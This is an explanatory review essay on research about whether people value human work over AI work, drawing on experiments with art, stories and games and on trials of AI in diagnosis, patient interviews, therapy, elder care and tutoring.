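People tend to judge a work more harshly when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments that give everyone the same picture, song or text and change only the label. An AI label lowered how much people liked paintings and how much they thought the paintings were worth. It lowered ratings even when participants said they could not tell human and AI works apart. Researchers usually attribute this to the value people place on the maker's effort, a connection with the maker, and the experience behind the work.

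Surveys suggest that people would also pay more for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative works made by humans.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether such opinions affect what people spend. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the acclaimed author Jason Brown. Half the participants learned that an AI had written it, and the other half believed it was Brown's. To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of work copying out text.

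Participants who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear drop, and found it less authentic and more predictable. But the two groups' average offers to finish the story differed by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, and the time they were willing to work differed by a few seconds. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the experiment rules out a premium of more than about 15%.

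After making their offers, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for a human's writing than for an AI's. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but had almost no effect on offers. These people were probably sincere about preferring human authors, since their ratings changed, but they were wrong about how that preference would affect their spending.

The experiment may have understated the preference for human-made work. Participants had already read half the story when they made their offers, so we can't tell how many would have refused to start one with an AI label. They also made their offers in private, whereas some people buy human-made things partly to show others what they value.

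People may also need to see human and AI work side by side before they care about the difference. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) had 250 people rate works on a scale and another 102 choose between two works. The choices showed a preference for human art that the ratings did not reliably detect. In the research behind *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued a human-made picture more when they compared it with AI-made ones, but Columbia Business School reports that they did not value it more when nothing referred to AI. If buyers in real markets behave the same way, the spread of AI art could raise the price of human work.

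### Exclusive goods

The best evidence for a premium comes from goods that few people can have. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people value something more when others want it and can't get it. In their first experiment, 118 people could buy a custom T-shirt at a random price between $1 and $15. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to pick one to three people who were not allowed to buy. The median offer from the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy. The buyers were not competing for the shirts, because everyone whose offer was above the random price got one.

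Further experiments helped to explain why. Many people seem to enjoy having something that others want but don't have. In auctions with 274 people, randomly excluding some of them raised the average bid by 78 cents. When the experimenters excluded the people who wanted the shirt least, bids rose much less. In an online experiment with 446 people, the product was a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Buyers offered an average of $3.67 when one other person might miss out, and 68 cents more when three might. The increase disappeared when buyers knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did.

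In the last experiment, 100 people made offers for the same print. The median offer rose 50%, from $4 to $6, when 40% of them would have no chance to buy it. Imas overstates this increase in his essay, where he writes that the median nearly doubled.

None of these four experiments compared human makers with machines. Imas and Graelin Mandel made that comparison in later research, in which people bid for art prints. According to Imas's essay, a human-made print was worth 44% more when there was one copy instead of many, and an AI-made print was worth 21% more.

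These percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not the human premium. If people would pay $10 for either print when there are many copies, they would pay $14.40 for the only copy of the human's print and $12.10 for the only copy of the AI's, a human premium of 19%. Whatever the starting prices, exclusivity raises the price of the human's print relative to the AI's by 19%.

Imas later described the experiment differently to Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He said that people paid real money and that the comparison was between a single print and one of 500. A human-made print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies, but he said there was "no difference" for AI-made prints. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work. The accounts differ on whether it adds any value to AI work, unless the 21% gain in the earlier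 one was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Imas gives no sample size or margin of error in either account, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Imas's explanation is that people regard anything an AI helped make as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. If so, the human premium should be largest for one-off objects and smaller for things people buy in bulk. An hour with a nurse is a one-off in that nobody else can have the same hour. But part of what Imas and Madarász measured was the pleasure of having something others go without, and a health service that gave everyone enough nursing would not provide that pleasure.

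The idea that the premium depends on why people buy something predates generative AI. *Creative destruction* cites a 2021 article by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, who found that people prefer human over robotic labor more strongly in "symbolic" consumption, where a purchase expresses something about the buyer.

### A market for computer games

*Creative destruction* reports an experiment by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, the most direct test so far of whether buyers value human involvement. Its three studies had 1,025 participants. In the first, 296 people designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, then became buyers of one another's games. An AI designed other games on its own. The second study recruited 180 people from creative industries as designers, and the third recruited 549 new buyers. Using the random-price procedure, buyers stated how much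 they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version of it.

In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's. Buyers in the third study rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished.

This gap shows which games people liked better. Conlon and Schwardmann also told only some buyers who had designed the games, to test whether buyers cared. If buyers valued human involvement, the AI's lead should have been smaller among those who were told. Across the two studies with buyers, the lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79).

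The labels gave buyers information they could not get from the games themselves. Buyers who saw no labels put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% on average for the AI's games and 58% for the humans'. Buyers who saw the labels noticed them, and later remembered them correctly for 93% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either. Yet most of the people in Abel and Johnson's experiment who said they would pay more for human writing gave writers' livelihoods as a reason.

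A modest premium is still possible. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, extends to a premium of about 6 or 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what buyers would pay for an amateur's game.

The human designers also used AI to write all the code, so the experiment tested whether buyers value human ideas. Someone who wanted a hand-programmed game would have had little reason to prefer either kind. Imas argues that AI involvement makes any product seem reproducible, so he could have predicted a small premium here or none.

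Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the games cost cents and that people played them only briefly. They expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with superstars, such as music and books. The buyers also had no relationship with the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that getting to know a producer might create a preference that a label does not. A parent whose child has had the same teacher for three years knows far more about that teacher than these buyers knew about the designers.

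### When customers choose between a person and a machine

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied parcel deliveries at 32 university campuses in China in 2024. Most people collected their own parcels, but they could also pay for a human courier or a robot to bring them. Robots made 57% of the 241,517 paid deliveries.

Small price changes had large effects. When one station cut the fee for a human courier from 2 yuan to 1 yuan, a saving of about 14 US cents, the robots' share fell by 27 percentage points. At another station, raising the robot's fee from 1.5 to 2.5 yuan reduced its share by 15 points. For many customers, the preference for a human or a robot was evidently worth less than a yuan. Delivery involves so little human contact that this is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about how patients would choose between a robot and a nurse.

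Customers also tended to repeat their last choice. Those who had last chosen a human courier were about 50 percentage points less likely than first-time users to choose a robot. This could reflect lasting differences in taste, or it could be habit, in which case more experience with robots might weaken the preference for people.

People sometimes prefer a machine because it doesn't judge them. In the delivery data, customers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to choose the robot for sex toys, condoms and lingerie than for other parcels. The pattern remained among parcels ordered by the same person. Li and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Holthöwer and van Doorn in which consumers felt less judged by a robot when buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. Many health problems are embarrassing too, so people could be willing to pay more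 for a machine than for a human in some kinds of care.

However, avoiding judgement does not always matter most. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would want AI to do if AI could do all of it. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

| Area | Average answer, from 0 (none) to 4 (all) | Answers of "none" |
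|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% |
| Learning | 2.26 | 10% |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 18% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 32% |

Respondents wanted the least automation for mental health, even though one might expect fear of being judged by a human provider to be strong there. They were also more worried about privacy in mental health than in most other areas. The company that runs a chatbot could keep a record of the conversation, even if the chatbot itself may not judge the patient.

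Across all tasks, respondents trusted a human worker and a human working with AI about equally, and trusted AI alone less. This fits Imas's picture of jobs in which machines do much of the work and a person stays involved. But the survey did not measure the human premium, because it asked what people would pay for AI to do each task, not what they would pay for a person to do it. Someone who does not want AI to do a task may prefer to do it themselves rather than pay someone else.

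### Why the results differ

People favour human work more when they rate it than when they pay for it, which partly explains why studies of ratings and studies of purchases disagree. Participants in the experiments with real money were also buying very different things.

| Experiment | Does the buyer keep an object? | Is it scarce? | Did AI help with the human version? | Human premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
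| Art prints (Imas and Mandel) | Yes | In some cases | No | Yes, and larger for a single copy |
| Story ending (Abel and Johnson) | No | No | Buyers believed not | None detected |
| Computer games (*Creative destruction*) | No | No | Yes | None detected |

AI help with the human version can't be the whole explanation, because Abel and Johnson found no premium even though participants believed that a well-known author had written the story unaided. Side-by-side comparison can't be the whole explanation either, because many buyers of the computer games saw both kinds with labels and still paid no more for the human-made ones.

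This leaves scarcity and ownership as the most likely reasons for the positive result. The experiments can't separate the two, because the only product buyers could keep was also the only one that was sometimes scarce. An experimenter could separate them by selling the only copy of a game, or by selling an unlimited number of signed prints.

Care and teaching differ from all three products because the customer spends time with the provider. Someone who doesn't mind whether a human designed a game might still strongly prefer that a human sit with their dying parent. Experiments in which people receive sympathetic messages labelled as written by a human or an AI come closer to this situation, but they usually measure feelings rather than spending.

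None of these studies measures how the human premium changes with the buyer's income, although the optimists' argument depends on it. In the earlier medical appointment example, the $40 patients would pay for a human to deliver the diagnosis would have to reach $50 once incomes and wages had doubled, which takes an income elasticity of about 0.32. After a second doubling it would have to reach $100, which takes an average elasticity of at least 0.66 over the two doublings. The required average moves closer to one with each further doubling.

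The evidence on income is limited and conflicting. Ma and co-authors (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found that customers were less keen on service robots in luxury settings than in ordinary ones, because they wanted to feel superior to whoever was serving them. This suggests that the premium for a human provider is higher where people spend more, though customers in luxury settings are not necessarily rich. In the delivery data, however, doubling a parcel's value made customers more likely to choose the robot, by less than one percentage point. Respondents with higher incomes in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also wanted slightly more automation, although that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

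## What AI can and cannot replace in health and personal care

Care for a sick or frail person includes diagnosis, treatment decisions, record-keeping, conversation, physical care such as washing and lifting, and watching for danger. AI can match or beat doctors at parts of diagnosis, but robots still do little of the washing and lifting. Few trials show machines replacing staff outright, partly because most kept a human in charge of every decision.

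Machines can affect jobs in care without replacing anyone. If software frees an hour of a nurse's time, the employer can give that hour to other patients or stop paying for it. If a chatbot reaches people who had no care before, nobody loses a job, although some of those people might otherwise have paid for human care later.

### Diagnosis

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible tumours. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got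 a correct all-clear.

Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have harmed them. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows that women did about as well with AI and perhaps better.

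AI-supported screening also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Giving every scan to one radiologist instead of two would cut the number of readings by 50%, so a 44% cut means that about 88% of scans had a single reader. Hospitals could not reduce readings much further without having AI read some scans alone.

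AI might be able to replace some of the radiologists who read mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with the first human reader on mammograms from 115,973 women. For every 1,000 women, the AI detected 9.3 cancers and the human 7.5, but the AI would have recalled 65 women for further tests and the human 55. Women rarely meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so a screening programme that used fewer radiologists would lose little human contact. ecancer reports that the shortage of health workers is currently one of the main arguments for adopting the technology, which suggests that hospitals would use the freed time to cover staff shortages.

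AI can also move work from specialists to general practitioners. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes AI that detects heart conditions from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Detecting these conditions ordinarily takes an expensive ultrasound scan. With the AI, general practitioners can do a job that used to need a cardiologist, so patients still see a doctor but specialists have less work.

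AI has had impressive results in diagnosing from a patient's whole case, but these are further from use in practice. Microsoft's MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). However, the cases were simulated, and real patients forget symptoms, leave things out and don't always turn up for tests.

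### Chatbots that question patients

Two recent studies had chatbots interview real patients before they saw a doctor. One of them, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two health centres in China. A chatbot called PreA asked about symptoms, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who had not. PreA worked equally well whether or not staff helped patients to use it.

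At those averages, a specialist could see 19 patients an hour instead of 14. Unless patients wanted about 40% more consultations, the hospital would need fewer hours from its specialists. Patients didn't seem to feel rushed. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of such systems, they rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44) and found the doctor more attentive. They also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so although their time with a human fell, their total time answering questions and talking rose by half.

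The trial does not show that PreA is as good as a nurse or family doctor who takes a history. The review points out that specialists in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested Google's chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients with a new complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and their doctors received the transcript and a list of possible diagnoses. The list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinic doctors' without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses similar in quality and the plans equally safe, but found the clinic doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

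The clinic doctors had AMIE's list and could examine the patient, so the study did not compare independent opinions. It also had no group of patients who skipped the chatbot, so it can't show whether using it improved anyone's health. The study only accepted patients who had a computer or tablet, spoke English as their main language and had no mental health complaint. Recruitment was so slow that the researchers raised the payment for taking part from $25 to $50.

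A physician also watched every chat live and spoke to the patient afterwards, so the study used more of doctors' time. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), these supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six and noted one statement that AMIE had made up. Doctors who read the transcript beforehand found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. Even if none of 100 chats needed stopping, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. AMIE could save much labor only if clinics withdrew the supervisors, and they would need far more evidence before doing so.

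About 16% of US adults already consult chatbots for health advice without supervision at least once a month, according to UCSF's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine.

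General-purpose chatbots could therefore produce the right answer but often failed to get the necessary facts from the user or explain the answer clearly. AMIE and PreA lead the conversation and ask follow-up questions, which may be why they did better, although no trial has compared the approaches directly. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which another specialised tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. Tools like this could replace some doctor visits and prompt others that patients would have put off.

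### Treatment decisions and records

Omnicuris, a medical education site, reports that the AI system AMIE also matched or outperformed primary care physicians in test scenarios that involved managing treatment over several visits, including difficult choices of medication. Evidence from real clinics is less encouraging.

The largest trial took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that physicians do in richer countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI system that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025.

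Reviewers judged a sample of 2,000 records. The odds that a diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI, with similar differences for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that AI had little room to reduce failures.

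The clinicians may also have failed to use some of the AI's good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts considered the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice unjustified. This fits Trammell's argument that a human who keeps the last part of a job can become its weak point. But following advice that experts considered sound would not necessarily have made patients healthier, so the trial cannot show that the AI would have done better alone.

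*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study in which hospital physicians received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human specialist. They rated the advice equally highly and followed it about equally often under either label. Doctors who ask a specialist for information therefore don't appear to value a human source for its own sake.

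Patients have less reason to want a person for record-keeping than for any other part of care, because typing up notes does not comfort them. AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and draft the record could free staff to spend more time with patients who need it. But better records do not automatically save time. In Kenya, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI, and patients were equally satisfied. The AI neither replaced clinicians nor let them see more patients, but it cost only about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify using it.

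### Conversation and comfort

Therapy is a harder case, because talking to someone is most of the treatment. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, and half went on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptoms fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list.

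The effect sizes were between 0.63 and 0.90 standard deviations across the three conditions, which is large for a psychological treatment. Users also trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists unrestricted access among the likely reasons for Therabot's success. People can open an app at three in the morning, when they usually cannot call a therapist.

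A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it receive no treatment and know it, so the trial shows that Therabot is better than nothing but not that it is as good as a therapist. That still matters a great deal to people who cannot afford a therapist or find one nearby. The participants had also answered advertisements on Facebook and similar sites, so people who refuse to confide in a machine probably never signed up.

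AI can also provide some of the reassurance that doctors now give. The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, describes a randomized trial in which an AI agent talked with prostate cancer patients before surgery to ease their anxiety and reduce their clinicians' workload. An exploratory analysis suggested that the AI could reduce anxiety even without a physician taking part. The researchers plan to send physicians the questions that the AI should not answer, and physicians would then review fewer of its replies.

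People prefer the same words, though, when they believe a human wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some were labelled as human-written. People found these more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

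The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings or care. That may explain why the physicians in the study of specialist advice, who wanted information rather than sympathy, didn't mind whether it came from an AI. Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated a "human" reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. A nurse who uses AI to draft kind messages may therefore save time but make the messages less valuable.

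The experiments with stories and games showed that ratings are a poor guide to what people will pay. But according to The Jerusalem Post, participants in Rubin and colleagues' research also chose humans over AI when they wanted emotional engagement, and were willing to wait days for a human reply when a chatbot's was available at once. Because waiting is a sacrifice, this is better evidence of demand than a rating, although it does not show how much people would pay.

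These findings are compatible with Therabot's success. Rubin and colleagues changed only the label, while a real chatbot also differs from a therapist in cost and availability. Even if each message from a machine is worth less than a person's, the machine can do more good over a month because people can use it whenever they need it. Human staff also get tired, and most people feel more empathy for those they know than for strangers.

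Researchers know less about AI companions, which provide company rather than treatment. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a study of Japanese nursing homes, cites a review of robots for older people that found some evidence of better mood and less loneliness, but describes this evidence as suggestive. Even if companions reduce loneliness, that would not show that they can replace human company. A talking robot may well make an older person with no visitors less lonely, but it could make someone lonelier if their family visits less often because of it. Studies that compare a companion with no company at all cannot detect loneliness caused by fewer visits.

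### Bodily care

Japan is the best place to study robots in personal care because it is short of care workers and has subsidised care robots since 2015. Its government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work is hard on the back and pays little. In 2017 the average care worker earned 965 yen an hour, only 7% more than the minimum wage.

Eggleston and her co-authors used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. Homes with robots may differ from others in many ways. For instance, they may buy robots because they can't find staff, which would make it look as if robots reduced employment. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures to estimate the effect of robots. A home was more likely to have a robot if its prefecture planned to subsidize many of them, and prefectures with and without subsidies otherwise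 had similar labor markets.

On this estimate, robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, and made it easier for homes to keep their staff. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents this as evidence that robots can complement carers rather than replace them.

All the extra staff were on temporary or part-time contracts. The survey did not record hours worked, so homes may have split full-time jobs into part-time ones, as the researchers acknowledge. This seems likely. An average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase is about 12 people. A home could probably not have afforded 12 more full-time workers when the government fixed its prices, its beds were nearly full and the researchers found no significant rise in revenue. A direct comparison, without the subsidies, showed only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with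 robots.

Later surveys point in the same direction, but the effects are small. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston) used surveys of homes from 2020 and 2022. Homes that doubled their monitoring robots from an average of 7.7 had about 3% more caregivers, or roughly one extra person, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. As robots took over a larger share of some tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards what the researchers call "human touch" tasks. These are correlations, and a growing home may both buy more robots and hire more people. The evidence is good enough to rule out large job losses from these robots, but not to show that they created many jobs.

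These studies also provide little evidence about more capable robots, because most of the machines in them could not have replaced a carer. In 2017, 15% of care homes had monitoring robots, 8% had devices that help staff lift residents, including frames that the carer wears, and only 3% had a robot that helped with bathing.

Recent advances have brought reliable and affordable care robots closer, but these robots remain far from general use. Eggleston and colleagues describe adoption outside Japan as exploratory and sporadic. They cite reviews in which feeding robots let patients eat more independently and automated baths replaced some of a carer's work. But someone has to maintain the robots and help residents use them, and few studies have found that the robots consistently reduce staff workload.

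### Watching over patients

In nursing homes, machines replace human effort most clearly in supervision. Sensors can alert staff when a resident has got out of bed or fallen, so staff don't have to check every room. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often, and 42% said they felt less mental strain.

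Robots may also benefit care home residents. The Cato Institute summary reports that homes that adopted robots, especially for monitoring, used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bed sores. But robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more on their own.

In care homes, a sensor can probably replace a check on a sleeping resident without anyone missing the visit. But a daytime visit may be a resident's only conversation for hours, so homes that count both as "monitoring" could cut human contact without intending to. Even where sensors replace checks, someone still has to come when an alarm sounds.

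### Presence, legal responsibility and the limits of robots

People remain in these tasks for different reasons, and only one of them is the preference that the optimists' argument relies on.

| Task | Main reason a person is still involved | Would better machines remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | Legal responsibility | Only if the rules change too |
| Questioning patients | Safety, and the need for a physical examination | Largely |
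| Treatment decisions | Legal responsibility | Only if the rules change too |
| Records | Someone must check for errors | Largely |
| Conversation and comfort | Many patients value a person | Not entirely |
| Washing, dressing and lifting | Robots cannot do most of it | Largely, but some people may still want a person |
| Watching for danger | Someone must respond to the alarm | Only with capable robots |

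Generally, only trained, licensed people may diagnose and treat patients, and they can lose their licence or be sued if they harm one. Researchers have so far tested AI within this system. According to ReachMD, the Kenyan clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions and patients never saw the AI's advice. AMIE presented its diagnoses as possibilities to discuss with a doctor. These sensible precautions mean the trials cannot show how patients would fare if no human were responsible.

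Legal responsibility can therefore protect jobs even where patients don't care who does the work, but it may not protect many. One radiologist can take responsibility for twice as many scans if AI does most of the reading, and a doctor who only approves treatment plans can approve many in a day. The number of diagnosticians could fall sharply even if the law required a human to sign every diagnosis.

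Staffing rules protect jobs more directly, but they don't explain how many people Japan's nursing homes now employ. The law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, while the average long-stay home has one for every 1.2. That figure counts part-time staff the same as full-time staff, but Eggleston and colleagues still conclude that the rule does not constrain the average home. Homes employ more people than the rule requires because residents need the care and machines can't provide it.

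Better robots would remove that reason, but it is not clear how residents would respond to them. Eggleston and colleagues cite research finding that nursing staff welcome help with lifting but worry about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people. Family carers in Hungary had similar reservations about feeding and personal care. But residents, who receive the care, may see it differently, and staff also have an interest in protecting their jobs. Some residents might find it less embarrassing to have a robot help them in the bathroom, just as Chinese students preferred a robot to deliver embarrassing parcels.

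The evidence that people prefer a person to a machine is strongest for comfort, which care homes and hospitals rarely sell separately. A resident who gets help with a bath also gets 20 minutes of conversation, and the price of the bath covers both. If a robot gave the bath, the resident's family or the government would have to decide whether to pay someone just to talk with the resident.

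## What AI can and cannot replace in teaching and childcare

A school, like a nursing home, provides several services together. Teachers explain things, set and correct practice, get pupils to work, keep them safe and help them learn to get along with others. Schools and universities also certify what students have learned. AI tutors can now explain material and correct work about as well as human tutors when the student is trying to learn. But many pupils who have an AI tutor barely use it, and no software can take charge of a classroom or look after a two-year-old.

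### What families pay for

Families buy some of these services separately. A private tutor mainly sells explanation, practice and encouragement. An exam board sells certification, and an after-school club sells supervision and company. But most families pay for them all together through taxes or tuition fees, so the price doesn't show how much they value each one.

Harvard and MIT have offered many of their courses free online since 2012, yet students pay high fees at universities whose lectures are no better. They are evidently paying for something besides explanation, such as the degree, the other students or a timetable that makes them work. An AI that explains calculus for almost nothing is therefore probably a bigger threat to private tutors than to universities. Supervision matters more with younger children, and parents who go out to work can't leave a seven-year-old at home with an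 AI tutor, however well it teaches maths.

### Explanation, practice and feedback

Kestin, Miller and colleagues' *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024) reports a trial in which 194 Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons, one in class and one with a purpose-built AI tutor. Tests straight after the lessons showed that students learned about twice as much from the AI tutor. They also took less time and felt more motivated with it, according to the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). The comparison was demanding because students in the class worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors. But the trial covered only two lessons at a very selective university.

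The tutor also depended on a good teacher. KQED reports that Kestin gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class. But a teacher has to write such notes only once, and the software can use them with any number of students.

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria is weaker evidence that AI can replace teachers. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues studied an after-school English programme in which secondary students used Microsoft Copilot for twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. The students' test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, and Vota (2025) reports that teachers led the roughly 800 participants through the sessions. The test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students would have picked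 up by taking part.

AI can also make students learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI help with maths practice among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The trial consisted of four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A second version, with instructions designed to protect learning, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm on the exam. Both versions ran on GPT-4, so the harm came from how the software was set up.

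*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of AI and human tutors. The researchers gave 2,383 people one hour to prepare for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school, with an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call or no tutor. On a new test straight afterwards, the AI-tutored students gained about 6 percentage points more than those without a tutor and 0.6 points less than those with human tutors, a gap small enough to meet the researchers' standard for equivalence. The results for the verbal section alone were too uncertain to establish equivalence. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session, while the researchers put the market rate for a human tutor at $75 an hour.

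The researchers excluded people who made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. This is sensible in a test of how well AI teaches, but it leaves out the students who most need someone to keep them working.

AI feedback on students' work also compares well with teachers' feedback. A trial in German secondary schools found no significant difference between the two in how well students revised their writing or wrote afterwards, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues' Stanford review of 52 causal studies.

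Students taught by AI may still want a human teacher as well. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a trial of surgical training on a simulator, 22 of the 23 medical students with an AI tutor said they would prefer learning from both an expert and the AI. The other student wanted only the AI. However, the students did not have to pay for the expert's time.

### Trials that lasted a semester or more

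Three trials published in 2026 followed students through ordinary courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning website Khan Academy, in remedial maths sessions in Tennessee.

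| Trial | Students | Length | Comparison group | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | Full terms, over three semesters | Classes that got AI a term later | +0.26 to +0.32 on exams without AI |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 at one university | One semester | Same or similar courses without the tutor | −0.29 to −0.37 in course grades |
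| Oreopoulos and Low | Low-scoring pupils at 18 middle schools | Two school years | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test |

Li and colleagues credit their positive result to the instructors, who knew their students and built tools such as role-playing exercises and coaches that ask questions instead of giving answers. This may be right, but the Maryland instructors also had some control over their assistant, since they chose the course materials it drew on and whether it explained things directly or tutored.

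How students used the assistant may matter more. At Maryland, about 74% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, while only 11% involved practice or test preparation. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. If those activities counted towards their grades, their grades could have fallen more than their knowledge did. The estimates are also imprecise. In the 19-university trial, the 95% confidence interval for the larger effect runs from 0.06 to 0.59.

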